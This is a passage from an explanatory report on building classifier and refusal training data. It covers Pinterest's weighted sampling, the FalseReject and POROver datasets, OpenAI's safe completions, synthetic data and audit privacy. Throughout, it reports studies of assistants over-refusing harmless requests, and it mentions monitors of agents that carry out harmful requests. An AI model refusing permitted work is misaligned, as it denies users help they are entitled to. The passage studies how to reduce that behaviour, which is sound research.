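Pinterest has used a more efficient version of this method every day for over a year to measure the share of views that go to posts breaking a given rule. Each post's chance of selection is roughly proportional to its views multiplied by a risk score from Pinterest's safety models. A language model labels the selected posts, and the system weights each result by the inverse of the post's chance of selection.

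If two posts have the same number of views but risk scores of 0.5 and 0.01, the first is 50 times as likely to be selected, and the second counts 50 times as much when selected. The sample contains many likely violations, but the weighting avoids exaggerating how common they are. In three policy areas, this method increased the share of violations in the sample 6- to 11-fold compared with sampling by views alone.

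Unlike in ordinary flagging, a low score reduces a post's chance of review but never makes it zero. In a simulation, Dobi and colleagues made the risk score much worse at recognizing violations. The average estimate stayed within 0.3% of the truth, but the confidence interval became 63% wider. If the labels are right, a risk score that misses veiled threats would therefore make an estimate less precise but not systematically too low.

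Relying too heavily on the risk score makes the estimates less precise. In another simulation with 10,000 labels, using the score narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%. Raising the score to the fourth power, which concentrates the sample on the riskiest posts, made the interval almost three times as wide as with the unchanged score, because the few low-scoring violations that still entered the sample had very large weights. When an estimate suddenly rises, Pinterest has experts check the violations that contributed most to it before accepting the change as real.

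According to *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (2026), the company also uses a reference set labeled by experts to evaluate labels from both people and the language model. Before Pinterest starts using a new measure, it compares the model's results with the majority view of three people.

Pinterest's system needs 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day for each policy area to detect week-to-week changes of about 5% to 7%. The company keeps the actual rates confidential. It uses the labels only for measurement, whereas OpenAI used its random stream for training data, so Pinterest's results do not show that a classifier trained on its labels would be better.

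### Harmless examples that look harmful

An audit can show that a classifier flags too many harmless conversations on some topic, but may not supply enough examples to correct the mistake. Developers can write or generate more.

*Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) shows how much it can matter to include harmless requests about harmful topics in training data. The researchers first trained probes to detect when an AI agent was about to carry out a harmful request, using harmless examples that avoided the harmful topics. These probes flagged 91% to 100% of 296 harmless requests about the same topics, such as requests for fact-checking or educational material. After retraining with such requests, the probes caught at least 98.4% of harmful requests at a false positive rate of 5%. A language model wrote the harmless requests, which followed fixed templates, so real requests would probably be harder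 to classify.

Matched harmless examples also reduced refusals in the refusal-trigger experiments described earlier. In *FalseReject*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) built a much larger collection of 16,000 harmless prompts that look harmful, covering 44 topics. They extracted people, places, objects and ideas from harmful prompts and had one language model write new prompts around them. Another model judged whether each prompt was harmless, and the first model used its feedback to revise the prompt. The researchers kept a prompt only if at least one model in a test group refused it and a final check found it harmless.

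Each training reply in FalseReject explains which meaning of the prompt would be safe and which would not, helps with the safe one, and warns about the other. Zhang and colleagues trained small models on 12,000 general examples and 1,300 from FalseReject, and compared them with models trained only on general examples. With the FalseReject examples, Llama 3 gave useful replies to 64.7% of difficult harmless prompts from OR-Bench, compared with 44.6% without them.

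The improvement did not come with a clear increase in harmful answers. Five models trained on the standard replies were each scored on four safety tests, and only two of the 20 scores fell, each by one percentage point or less. But the scoring method has a serious weakness, because it counts a cautious partial answer as a success for both harmless and harmful prompts. A model that gave such an answer to everything would get a perfect score even if it could not tell harmless prompts from harmful ones. The fixed structure of the training replies encourages such answers.

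### Retraining a model that already refuses too much

Training on a general collection of harmless prompts may miss the ones that a particular model wrongly refuses. In *POROver*, Karaman, Zabir and colleagues (2024) therefore gave the model harmless prompts from OR-Bench to find the ones it refused, and paired each refusal with a helpful reply from GPT-4o. They then used preference training, which makes a model more likely to produce the better reply in each pair. The training data also included harmful prompts, for which the safer reply was the better one.

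When the researchers left harmful prompts out of training, the model became much less safe and only slightly more helpful, perhaps because it had learned to comply with everything. A company that trained an assistant only on users' complaints about needless refusals could have the same problem.

The quality of the replies used in the earlier refusal training also affected over-refusal. After training on 2,000 safe replies from the older GPT-3.5, the model answered only 11.1% of the harmless OR-Bench prompts. With replies from GPT-4o, it answered 57.6%, but the researchers needed 20,000 of them to reach about the same level of safety.

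Lu and colleagues tried to prevent over-refusal by applying a method called contrastive refinement before refusal training. The method uses 250 harmless prompts that look harmful and 500 harmful ones to move the model's internal representations of the two groups apart. This should weaken the spread of refusals between similar prompts.

The table compares these methods on Llama models with 8 billion parameters. All three studies used harmless prompts from OR-Bench, but different harmful prompts. For FalseReject, the harmless column includes partial answers.

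| Method | Harmless prompts answered, without | Harmless prompts answered, with | Harmful prompts handled safely, without | Harmful prompts handled safely, with |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| FalseReject | 44.6% | 64.7% | 94.7% | 95.6% |
| POROver | 57.6% | 82.1% | 98.6% | 97.9% |
| Contrastive refinement | 59% | 85% | 93% | 91% |

After POROver, the model gave about five more unsafe replies to 655 harmful prompts, which could be chance. POROver's gain in helpfulness may be specific to OR-Bench, because the training and test prompts came from the same collection. On XSTest, the model answered only four more of the 250 harmless prompts, but it had already answered 89% of them and had little room to improve.

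Contrastive refinement increased the share of unsafe replies from 7% to 9% and reduced the model's general knowledge, with accuracy on one set of science questions falling from 56% to 51%. A smaller model, however, became safer with the method. Adding the same 250 harmless prompts to ordinary training did not help Llama 3 on OR-Bench, so the method's benefit must have come from how the researchers used the prompts.

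All three methods address refusals triggered by harmless wording. They do little to correct selection bias, since a kind of abuse that nobody flagged is still missing from the harmful examples. The researchers tested them only on benchmarks, so their effect on ordinary requests is unknown.

*Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025) gives harmful examples different weights and adds context to the refusals. In *Please refuse to answer me!*, Qi, Lyu and colleagues (2026) avoid retraining by adjusting the probability of a refusal as the model writes its reply. They base the adjustment on a comparison of the model's likely replies with and without an extreme safety instruction. This could help a company that cannot retrain its model, but it leaves the biased training data in place.

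### Judging the reply instead of the request

OpenAI's safe-completion training makes the label on a request less important, because the reward is the reply's safety score multiplied by its helpfulness score, both between 0 and 1. In the custody case, a flat refusal might score 1 for safety and 0.1 for helpfulness, for a reward of 0.1. An explanation of how courts and process servers locate people might score 1 and 0.7, for a reward of 0.7. If a reply that revealed the address broke the privacy policy and scored 0 for safety, its reward would be 0 however helpful it was. The assistant learns to give the explanation even if a reviewer has wrongly labelled the request as stalking.

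OpenAI also had to change its policy on wrongdoing. The old policy required models to refuse anything that too closely resembled a request for instructions. The new one bases refusal on whether the reply would make harmful action substantially easier, so a model can broadly describe common car theft methods without teaching someone to steal a car.

In the controlled comparison described earlier, human reviewers judged 90% of the safe-completion model's replies safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the safe-completion model's reply more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's in 30%. The reviewers did not see OpenAI's policy, so the result does not merely reflect the rules used in training.

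Yuan and colleagues found that the method slightly reduced safety on malicious requests for help with wrongdoing. They argue that the additional failures were probably less severe, because the model tended to give less detailed and less practical help when it failed.

Safe completions have stronger evidence from real use than the other training methods, since the test prompts came from ChatGPT users. But OpenAI chose prompts related to safety, so the results do not show how often the model would refuse ordinary requests. The method also moves some of the labelling problem to the models that score replies. If those models learned from biased examples to score any information about locating a person as unsafe, the assistant would still learn to refuse the custody question.

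### Replacing flagged conversations with synthetic data

Synthetic examples can supply kinds of harm that a flagging system has never caught, without using anyone's private conversation. OpenAI used them to start training its moderation classifier when it had almost no examples of self-harm. It prompted GPT-3 with a template that specified a narrator, setting and writing style, and sometimes told the model not to use the phrase "self-harm". Banning the phrase made the model produce less obvious examples, which a keyword rule would miss.

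Markov and colleagues generated twice as many synthetic examples as they had in their labelled training set, and labelled each one by what they had asked a language model to write. Adding these examples made the classifier worse. A model asked for a hateful text may write something harmless, and nobody had checked whether each text matched its label. When people instead labelled the examples and inspected them for bias, adding them improved performance.

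Synthetic harmless prompts can be too easy. *The Safety Operator* (2026) found that models almost never refused prompts with openly protective wording, such as a request to explain security measures that prevent an attack. Models refused about 18% to 20% of harmless prompts that were more ambiguous and shared sensitive keywords with harmful ones. A developer who generated only the easier kind could wrongly conclude that an assistant does not over-refuse. Even the harder prompts were only 12 to 14 words long, so they could not include a user who explains her reason in a later message.

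Generated data also spares reviewers some of the most distressing work. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) used a language model to write records of AI agents carrying out harmful requests, and other models to label where the harm began. Nobody had to read large volumes of harmful material, which protects reviewers more dependably than blurring or softening it.

A synthetic data generator can produce only the kinds of misuse that its developers ask for or its source examples suggest. If a company uses its flagged conversations as models for new examples, it may produce more of what its system already catches. OpenAI also got much better results with real traffic in the categories it tested, as described earlier. Synthetic data is therefore more useful for filling known gaps than for replacing users' conversations entirely, and a company still needs an audit to find unknown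 gaps.

### The privacy cost of random audits

An audit requires a person or a model to read private conversations that gave no cause for suspicion. In the example above, the reviewers read 4,998 harmless conversations to find two harmful ones. A more precise audit with 150,000 labels would expose thousands of users' medical questions, family disputes and work documents to review.

Flagging also reduces users' privacy. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* describes monitoring as a form of surveillance and warns about false alarms. The monitors in its tests also flagged many users whose harmful requests the agent was about to decline anyway. Sending all of these cases to human reviewers would intrude on users without preventing any harm. An audit that helps a company remove unnecessary flags could therefore reduce the number of private conversations that people read.

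Companies can limit the intrusion on users' privacy. OpenAI masked personal information before choosing samples for its moderation classifier. Pinterest separates the content it labels from users' identities, restricts access to the data and limits how long it keeps them. It uses a language model for most of the reading, and people check only a portion. These measures probably protect Pinterest's users better than they would protect an assistant's users, because a long conversation can identify someone even without a name. The custody case, for example, might include the town, the children's ages and the date of the hearing.

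Letting users opt out of training protects their privacy but can create a bias. Under Anthropic's consumer terms, conversations from users who have opted out can enter training only if they are flagged. If lawyers opted out more often than other users, their conversations would make up a larger share of the flagged examples than of the unflagged ones, and a classifier could learn to associate legal language with harm. The company could avoid this by taking both kinds of examples only from users who allow training, but it would lose some of the harmful examples that make flagged data valuable.
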